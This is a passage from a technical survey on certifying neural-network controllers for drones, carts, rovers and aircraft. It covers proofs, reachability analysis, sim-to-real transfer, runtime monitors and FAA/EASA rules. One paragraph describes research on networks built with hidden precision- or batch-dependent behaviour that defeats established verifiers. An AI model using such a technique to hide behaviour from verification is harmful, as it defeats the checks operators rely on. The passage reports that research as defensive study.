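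The certificate guarantees invariance, meaning that a pendulum that starts in the region never leaves it under any sequence of permitted torques. The certificate's limit on the size of deviations is a weaker guarantee because the experiment uses γ = 100. Under the strongest permitted torque, this allows a long-run root-mean-square deviation of 7.5 in combined angle and speed, which hardly restricts the pendulum. However, the limit shrinks in proportion to the torque, and with no torque it guarantees that the pendulum settles upright.

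The guarantee is slightly weaker than the area suggests, for two reasons. The area includes a pendulum state if the proof covers it for at least one setting of the controller's two internal variables, so a controller that always starts with both at zero may have a smaller guaranteed region. The verification also omits a tiny ball around the point where the pendulum is upright and there is no disturbance. At that point both sides of the inequality are zero, and the verifier handles only strict inequalities, so the ball needs a separate argument.

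The second experiment covers every motor whose strength stays between 75% and 125% of nominal, whether constant or varying. It would not cover the cart's worn motor, which is at 60%. The general method allows an uncertain plant and an external disturbance together, but the experiments treat them separately.

### Putting the certificate into the training loss

In Junnarkar and colleagues' method, low training loss makes a proof likely, but the verifier must then confirm it. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) instead computes guaranteed bounds at every training step, so the certificate is complete when the loss reaches zero.

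The proof establishes contraction, meaning that any two runs of the closed loop approach each other exponentially. A second network learns a measure of the distance between states. Contraction holds if the eigenvalues of a matrix G, which depends on the state, the controller and this distance, meet a condition throughout the region. Bound propagation gives an interval for each entry of G, and the condition has to hold for every matrix whose entries lie within these intervals.

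Their main example is a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, so G has 100 entries. Checking every combination of the entries' smallest and largest values would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, more than 10³⁰. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem on interval matrices that reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training extended the region in a hundred stages and took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The final region spans 20 metres in each direction, speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees.

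The drone is a larger system than the pendulum, but its certificate is narrower. It accounts for neither disturbances nor limits on the commands, and it doesn't prove that the drone stays in the region. In simulation, some runs left the region, though they returned and settled on the intended path.

By a standard argument, contraction limits how far a disturbance can shift the drone's state, as long as the drone and the shortest path between the runs being compared stay in the region. With a contraction rate of 0.1 and the experiment's limits on the learned distance, a persistent disturbance of size d can shift the state by at most √50 × d/0.1, or about 71d. For d = 0.1, the bound is about 7, in a measure that combines position, speed and angle. If the whole shift were in position, it could be up to about 7 metres, more than a third of the region's width.

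### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis, which needs no Lyapunov function, starts from a set of states, computes a set that contains all possible next states, and repeats this for each time step. If none of the sets contains a failure state, no permitted disturbance can cause a failure within the time covered.

Suppose the cart starts within 0.1 of the middle and pushes are at most 0.5. The exact limits on |x| after one, two and three steps are 0.55, 0.775 and 0.8875, and they never exceed 1. A program that bounds the position and the command separately would compute 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.65 after one step and 0.65 + 0.325 + 0.5 = 1.475 after two. The cart is safe, but this program could not prove it for even two steps. Each bound is calculated from the previous one, so the errors grow with time.

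*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses Taylor models to slow this growth. Each set is represented as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error, which preserves most of the dependence between variables. For the neural networks, the program uses the same kind of straight-line bounds as α,β-CROWN.

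One test of the program used a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The sets it computed were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position directions as those from dense random sampling, and the calculation took 0.2 seconds. Sampling can only underestimate the true set, so the real excess may be smaller than 37%. On a ten-joint arm, the computed range for one coordinate of the hand was 0.84, compared with 0.48 from sampling. Dividing the starting set into 512 parts reduced the computed range to 0.74.

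Shen and Chou also add the size of the reachable sets to the training loss. This made the sets much tighter and ordinary performance only slightly worse. But over runs five times as long, the sets for the trained quadrotor controller became infinitely large in 42% of cases. Splitting the starting set reduced this to 24%. The uncertainty in these tests is in the starting state, and a force that pushes at every step would enlarge the sets further.

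### Working backwards from failure

Another approach starts from the failure states and computes every state from which some disturbance can lead to them. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this with a value function, which gives the smallest margin to failure that any allowed disturbance can produce within a time limit. If a state's value is positive, no allowed disturbance can cause failure from that state within the limit. The method computes the values on a grid of states, starting at the time limit and working backwards.

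In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply the method to measurement errors. They treat the controller, the sensors and the plant as one system whose only inputs are the disturbances and the measurement errors. When the controller is a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds the commands the network could issue in each grid cell given any permitted error. The calculation then assumes the worst command within these bounds.

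In one of their tests, a rover moves around an obstacle at 1 metre per second. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons steers it, with position errors of up to 0.5 metres along each axis and heading errors of up to 0.1 radians. Lin and colleagues also analysed the same controller with NNV 2.0, an established tool that propagates sets. The table gives the volume of states that each method could not prove safe.

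| Time covered (s) | Lin and colleagues | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

Over a 2.5-second horizon, the first method certifies at least two thirds of the volume of starting states that NNV 2.0 leaves unproved. An engineer with only NNV 2.0 might have rejected a controller that is safe from most of those states. The method computes its solution numerically on a grid, so its accuracy depends on how fine the grid is.

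Random testing errs in the opposite direction, by missing unsafe states. Lin and colleagues tested another rover controller, one that plans ahead to compute its commands, by simulating 10,000 runs from each grid state with random measurement errors. The estimated unsafe region stopped changing after about a tenth of the runs, yet it still omitted many unsafe states. For several of these, the reachability method found a sequence of errors that causes a collision.

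The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. The rover has three. In a further test, the measurement error grows with time, so time becomes a fourth dimension, and the calculation needs 100 points in each dimension, or 100 million in total. Bounding a neural controller on this grid took about half an hour. A fifth dimension at the same resolution would multiply the number of points by 100.

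### The size of provable systems

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The following table compares three of the benchmarks with the systems above.

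| Plant | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Time covered | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Junnarkar and colleagues) | 2, plus 2 in the controller | 8 neurons in total | Unlimited | Torque up to 10% of the motor's limit |
| Rover (Lin and colleagues) | 3 | 2 layers of 128 | 2.5 s | Measurement errors |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Up to 0.0001 in acceleration |
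| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 layers of 20 | 5 s | None |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | The car ahead brakes |
| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | 2 layers of 32 | While in the region | None |

The benchmarks start from small sets of initial states. The unicycle begins within a square of 5 centimetres, at a speed known to within 0.01 metres per second, and must reach a target within ten seconds. In the cruise-control task, two cars start roughly 80 to 100 metres apart, with speeds known to within 0.2 metres per second, and the tool must show that they keep a safe distance after the front car begins to brake. A certificate for one scenario does not cover another with a different speed or harder braking. The disturbance in the unicycle task is far smaller than the forces that researchers use in adversarial training.

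Proofs remain confined to such tasks for reasons beyond network size. RARL's walker has a smaller network than the rover, but it has 17 state variables, and the forces on it change abruptly when its feet strike the ground. No plant in the table has both that many state variables and such abrupt changes in force. Sasaki and colleagues also point out that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so the computing time of every known method grows steeply in the worst case.

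### A failed proof and a failing controller

A verifier can return "unknown" for a safe controller, sometimes only because of how the calculation is written. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example with two algebraically identical expressions, where the proof requires showing that the value is never positive. Given the same ranges for the variables, interval arithmetic bounds the first expression between −5 and 0, which completes the proof, but bounds the second between −5.75 and 1.5, which is too loose. The second expression uses the same variable in several places, and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as if it could take a different value.

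Even a "falsified" result can reflect a flaw in the proof rather than in the controller. Suppose an engineer chooses a function for the cart with V = x² to the right of the middle and V = 4x² to the left. The set where V is at most 1 then extends from −0.5 to 1. From x = −0.5, a push of −0.5 moves the cart to −0.75, where V is 2.25. The verifier correctly reports that the cart can leave the set, but pushes of this size can never move the cart off the track, so the engineer needs to change the function, not the controller.

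To prove that a controller fails, a tool must find a complete run that starts in a permitted state and reaches a failure under permitted disturbances. CORA, one of the four competition tools, first looks for such a run by random simulation. Ordinary simulation has small numerical errors, so CORA then checks the run with reachability analysis before it reports a violation.

### What the proof assumes

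A certificate applies to a model of the system, and the tools simplify that model in different ways. Junnarkar and colleagues verify a pendulum model that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, with a simple approximation of the motion within each step. Their controller receives the exact angle and speed, so the proof doesn't account for sensor error. The immrax tool assumes that the network updates its command continuously, but in the competition's benchmarks the network updates it at fixed intervals. Shen and Chou's guarantees apply to the equations in their program, some of which are neural networks fitted to data. Rounding errors and differences between the model and the real plant can also invalidate a certificate.

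A certificate, like an estimate of the failure rate, applies only to the weights that were checked, and it may be impossible to certify the controller again after retraining.

Someone also has to choose the bound on the disturbance. In another test by Lin and colleagues, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. They used a collection of test images to set limits on the estimation error. If the errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of those images, the aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that cover 99.7%, the calculation produces a sequence of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway.

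About one test image in 300 therefore has an error that the proof does not cover. At ten images a second, a 20-second run has 200 images. If such errors were independent and as common in operation as in the test set, roughly half of all runs would contain at least one. Most of these runs would probably still end safely, because a single bad image changes the steering only briefly. But the proof does not establish this, so the engineer would need an estimate of the failure rate for those runs.

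## Applying a simulated result to the physical system

A failure rate from a simulator and a proof from a verifier both describe a model of the plant. Either result applies to a real drone or car only under three conditions:

- The real plant responds to commands nearly as the model does.
- The real disturbances stay within the set that the proof covers, or occur as often as the assumed distribution implies.
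- The network on board computes the same commands as the tested or verified network.

As with the cart's worn motor, an engineer can count an error in the plant model as an extra disturbance. If the real cart always ends a step 0.05 further to the right than the model predicts, the proof covers pushes of up to 0.45 instead of 0.5. Under the Gaussian disturbance from the earlier example, the same error raises the chance of failure at a given step from 1.5 to 5 in 100,000.

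An engineer can check the second condition while the plant runs. If the cart's position sensor is exact, the push in each step is w = x(next) − x − u, and any value above 0.5 means the proof did not apply to that step. Ten hours at 50 steps per second give 1.8 million values. If none exceeds 0.5 and the steps are independent, the chance of a larger push is at most 1.7 in a million per step, with 95% confidence. Gusts last longer than one step, so the steps are not independent and the true limit is weaker. The value of w also includes errors in the plant model, which this calculation cannot separate from pushes.

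### Measuring the gap between a model and a simulator

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate the error of a simple mathematical model by comparing it with a detailed simulator that includes random effects. The result is a function γ(x, u), which limits the error separately for each state x and command u. A single number for the whole region would have to be as large as the worst error anywhere in it. The procedure has five steps:

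1. Choose sample states so that every state in the region lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. For each sample state and each possible command, compute the model's next state. Run the simulator for one step many times from the same state, and average the results.
3. Fit a function that lies at least δ₁ above the measured difference at every sample, and keep it as low as possible.
4. Add an allowance for the states between the samples, which depends on ε and on how quickly the model, the simulator and the fitted function change with the state. Add a second allowance δ₂ for sampling error.
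5. Design the controller for the simple model, treating γ as the bound on an extra disturbance.

The confidence comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution whose variance is at most a known value M. The average of N runs misses the true mean by more than δ with probability at most M/(δ²N). For the cart with a wind of variance 0.04, the average of 1,000 runs is off by more than 0.02 in at most 10% of cases. With 10,000 runs, this bound falls to 1%. The bound is loose for Gaussian wind, where the actual probability for 1,000 runs is only about 0.2%.

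Sangeerth and colleagues tried the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on an earlier version of the gap function, which treated the simulator as free of randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position. The controller based on the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs, with a stated guarantee of 95.95%. In a second test, a pendulum had to stay within limits on its angle and speed. The earlier method failed, and the new one succeeded on average over 1,000 runs, with a stated guarantee of 93.8%.

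These percentages apply to the average path, not to individual runs. The function γ limits the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's mean next state. Zero-mean Gaussian wind does not change the cart's mean next state, so this difference would be zero however strong the wind was, even though a strong wind throws the cart off the track.

The printed figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. For the TurtleBot, the variance limit is 0.007 for each position coordinate and the tolerance is 0.01. With 1,000 runs, the inequality gives an error probability of 7%, not the paper's 0.28%, and the combined guarantee would be about 57%. The inequality also limits the error for only one combination of state and command at a time, but the guarantee has to hold for all of them together. The gap is about 0.11 metres per step in each direction, but the robot can move at most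 0.01 metres in a step. If the error could be that large in the worst direction at every step, no controller could keep the robot away from an obstacle. The 1,000 runs without a collision are therefore better evidence than the guarantee's percentage. By the 3/n rule, they put the collision probability from that starting position below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Neither controller was a neural network, and both were tested only in simulation. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, and they leave measurements on real systems to future work. The procedure needs far more data than a real robot could supply, because it repeats every combination of state and command 1,000 times, and the TurtleBot has 441 possible commands.

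### Choosing which trained controller to deploy

A training run produces many versions of a controller. The average return continues to fluctuate after it has levelled off, and engineers often pick a version by trying several on the robot. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) studied whether a simulator can predict which version will do best. Khor and Weng trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk in simulation, then ranked versions of the controller by their average reward on the real robot. Thirteen versions stepped in place on a flat floor, and five others walked over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs.

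Their own predictor is a worst-case estimate. It starts from the rewards recorded in simulation and makes the bad moments more frequent, up to a limit k. If q(s) is how often situation s occurred in the simulator, the new frequencies ρ(s) must satisfy

sum of ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

and among all such frequencies the program picks those with the lowest average reward. Suppose controller A earns 10 in 90% of steps and 0 in the rest, while controller B always earns 8.5. A leads by 9 to 8.5 in the simulator. With k = 0.25, the share of A's bad steps can rise from 10% to 25%, which lowers its average to 7.5. B's average does not change, so B now ranks first.

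The table compares the predicted rankings with the real ones. A coefficient of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order. The last column uses a reward based only on keeping the torso upright and steady.

| Predictor | 13 versions, flat floor | 5 versions, uneven floor | 5 versions, uneven floor, torso only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in training | Negative | – | – |
| Simulation without disturbances | Below 0.25 | – | −0.3 |
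| Simulation with a learned adversary | Below 0.25 | – | – |
| Simulation with pushes on the feet | – | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Worst-case estimate | Up to 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

The adversary, trained separately against each version, predicted the ranking on the flat floor slightly less well than the ordinary simulation did, which is not very surprising, since nothing disturbed the real robot there. Khor and Weng do not report the adversary's predictions for the uneven floor, where they would have been more informative. Still, picking the version with the highest training return would have been no better than picking at random.

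The worst-case estimate looks promising, but the evidence for it is weak. A coefficient of 0.55 with 13 versions falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is the best result over several values of k. With only five versions, a random order gives a coefficient of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time and 0.3 or more about a third of the time. Khor and Weng offer no rule for choosing k before the real ranking is known. Their proof that the estimate never ranks worse than the plain simulation relies on the claim that the new frequencies reduce the variance of the reward. For controller A in the example, the variance rises from 9 to about 19, so the proof does not hold in general.

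### When the deployed network computes something else

Verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. A computer stores each number with only 53 binary digits in the common 64-bit format, and rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. The order depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once.

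Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that differences in how a network is computed can defeat a verifier. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and built versions with a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain ways of computing. One version was right on 98.11% of the test images in 64-bit arithmetic but on 0.11% in 32-bit. Another dropped from 98.11% to 0.11% on the same processor and with the same software when the program handled ten images at a time instead of one.

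They then ran ten configurations of established verifiers on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in the network that depends on precision and in the hardest of three networks that depend on the order of additions, but detected it in the easiest of the three. The configurations included β-CROWN, one of the methods used in the α,β-CROWN program that certified the pendulum.

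The verifiers do account for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact value. A computer that adds in a different order can produce a value outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation, the simplest way to compute bounds, remains valid if the deployed program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. On a graphics processor that runs many operations in parallel, the order can change between runs.

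These networks were classifiers deliberately designed to fail, so the experiment does not show how often rounding matters in an ordinarily trained controller. The risk is most direct when the buyer does not trust the controller's supplier. For other controllers, the risk depends on the size of the proof's margin. The cart's proof for pushes of up to 0.5 has no margin, so an error of one millionth in the command could carry the cart past the end of the track. A proof limited to pushes of up to 0.49 tolerates errors of up to 0.01 in every command, far more than rounding normally causes in a network of this size.

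### Proofs that allow for rounding

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) build this margin into proofs that hold for unlimited time. The title refers to a game in which a "Demon" chooses the commands and an "Angel" chooses the errors in sensors, motors and arithmetic, up to fixed limits.

Their introductory example is a robot in a corridor that sets its speed v once every T seconds. If the wall is at distance p and the robot can only move forward, it is safe as long as Tv is at most p. This rule works only with perfect arithmetic and motors. At the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, so the slightest error moves the robot into it. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can still add up until the robot hits the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can stay safe with a speed error of up to δ by choosing v so that T(v + δ) is at most p. With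 T = 1 second and δ = 0.25 metres per second, a robot at the wall must back away at 0.25 metres per second or more.

The method has four steps:

1. Start from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in every state, together with a proof that any controller that obeys it is safe.
2. Check that the envelope contains, in every state, at least one command that remains safe under all permitted errors. The forward-only robot fails this check.
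3. Verify that the neural network's command remains safe in every state under all permitted errors.
4. Generate a program for the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, and limit its total rounding error to the amount that the proof allows.

For the corridor robot, a 32-bit program had a worst-case rounding error of about 0.000005, tens of thousands of times smaller than the permitted 0.25. By accepting larger errors, Teuber and colleagues needed at most 17 bits per number and cut the computing time from 68 to 30 processor cycles. However, errors from inaccurate motors count toward the same limit, so if rounding uses all of it, there is no room left for motor error.

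The method was applied to two cruise-control networks with 256 neurons each and to two networks with 270 neurons that warn pilots of an impending collision.

| Network | Verification with exact arithmetic (min) | Verification with errors (min) | Generating the program (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Cruise control, three choices | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
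| Collision warning, "do not climb" active | 18.9 | 27.5 | 1.7 |
| Collision warning, "do not descend" active | 15.8 | 19.1 | 1.8 |

The first network already had a published safety proof, but its envelope failed the second step because it assumed that the car could always brake at exactly its maximum rate. Slightly weaker braking would have invalidated the guarantee. Teuber and colleagues changed the envelope and proved the network safe under the new one for acceleration errors of up to 1.0.

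The second cruise-control network chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. When two choices score almost equally, a rounding error can change the decision. The proof therefore has to show that the car stays safe with either command.

These networks are much larger than the eight-neuron pendulum controller, but each proof relies on an envelope already proven safe. The two collision-warning networks also belong to a larger set that is unsafe as a whole. Teuber and colleagues measured the computing time with a hardware compiler and did not run the networks on a car or an aircraft.

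### Handing control to a verified backup

With runtime assurance, an engineer can use a neural controller without proving anything about it. A monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. If the command could take the plant out of its safe set, a switch replaces it with the command of a simpler controller that has been proven safe.

Suppose an unverified network drives the cart, pushes are at most 0.3, and the backup is the original controller u = −0.5x. The monitor accepts the network's command u only if |x + u| is at most 0.7. After an accepted command, the cart is at most 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 from the middle. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup brings the cart to at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 from the middle. The cart therefore stays on the track whatever the network computes. At x = 0.6, for example, the monitor accepts a command of −0.1 but rejects one of +0.3, which would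 move the cart to 0.9 before the push. The backup then commands −0.3.

The proof covers three components.

| Component | What the proof must show | How it can fail on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It rejects every dangerous command, even with sensor error | With a position error of 0.2, the threshold has to drop from 0.7 to 0.5 |
| Switch | It acts before the dangerous command does | If the motor can move the cart by 0.8 and the switch is one step late, the cart can leave the track from the middle |
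| Backup | It keeps the plant safe from every state in which it may take over | A push above 0.5 can defeat it at the end of the track |

On a vehicle that cannot stop at once, the monitor has to act well before the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe region. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and a half-second delay in switching control away from the network adds another 10. If the network accelerates the car during the delay, the distance is longer still.

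The neural network needs no proof, so engineers can retrain it against a new adversary without redoing the safety proof. They still have to test it, because a poor network would leave the backup in control most of the time, and the car would be safe but might hardly make progress. Robustness training improves ordinary performance in such a system and reduces interventions, while the safety claim depends on the other components. The three conditions at the start of this section still apply to those components, although a monitor with a one-line formula is much easier to check for rounding errors than a network.

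Writing the monitor's formula by hand can easily introduce mistakes. ModelPlex, a method that Teuber and colleagues use, derives it from the proven control envelope. The formula can be used to check commands during operation or to prove in advance that the network never breaks the rule. Their second step also matters for the backup, because if some state has no command that survives small errors, as with the forward-only robot at the wall, no backup can guarantee safety there. A monitor based on an envelope that includes such a state would hand over control too late.

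### What the aviation authorities ask for

Aviation has the most detailed rules for software that can cause a crash, and its authorities are now extending them to learned components. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says it expects the existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for a network whose weights no longer change, because those regulations specify the result: the system must perform its intended function, and its failures must not create an unacceptable hazard. Under the detailed software guidance, however, engineers are expected to trace each part of a program back to a requirement, which nobody can do for the thousands of weights in a network. The FAA also doubts that engineers can list in advance all the ways a network might fail, which the usual failure analysis requires.

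The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Designers of a learned system must consider the full range of operating conditions over the product's life and monitor the system in service. Each retrained version goes through safety assurance again. The FAA regards safety assurance for learning systems as a research topic. It mentions several possible replacements for traceability: formal methods, testing tools suited to learned components, and extensive stress tests of the network, followed by tests of the whole system and the aircraft.

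The FAA wants to gain experience where failures do the least harm. Aviation software has five assurance levels, based on how dangerous a failure would be. For small drones, the FAA suggests that the second-lowest level may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. On passenger aircraft, it would begin with functions whose failure has only minor consequences. Neural flight controllers are therefore likely to be approved first on small drones, where the evidence required is less demanding than for an airliner.

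In Europe, the responsible body is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA described the evidence it expects in a discussion paper of 2026. Developers have to show that the system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the range of conditions in which it may operate. The evidence includes:

- defined requirements, with verification and validation against them
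- tests of robustness
- controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data are representative
- monitoring of performance, and control over which version is in use
- a link to the safety assessment of the aircraft.

A declared operational domain resembles the disturbance set used in a proof, but is difficult to convert into one. For example, the domain may specify winds of up to 15 metres per second, but the proof requires a limit on the force at every time step. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning such operating assumptions into evidence about a network.

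Binding European rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2), and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. A network that stabilises an aircraft without human oversight seems to fall outside both levels.

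Neither the FAA nor EASA treats a training method as sufficient evidence. The FAA states that the types of evidence are "not predetermined" and settles them with each company in project-specific papers. EASA requires developers to document the learning process, because a network's behaviour depends on it, but also to verify the result and test its robustness. Training a controller against an adversary may help it pass those tests but does not replace them. Tests alone are not enough either, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), whose *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* applies the established principles for high-risk computer systems to machine learning.

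No neural controller appears to have been approved yet for a flight-critical role on a commercial aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes AI there as still limited to supporting decisions, and expects manufacturers to seek approval first for narrow functions that engineers can verify thoroughly. The article is a trade magazine's account, not a register of approvals, and it does not cover experimental aircraft or small drones. The closest comparable system in service standards is ACAS X, the collision-warning system that researchers examined with adaptive stress testing. The FAA notes that the developers of ACAS X used machine learning to produce the risk models behind its warnings, but a pilot decides how to respond to them.
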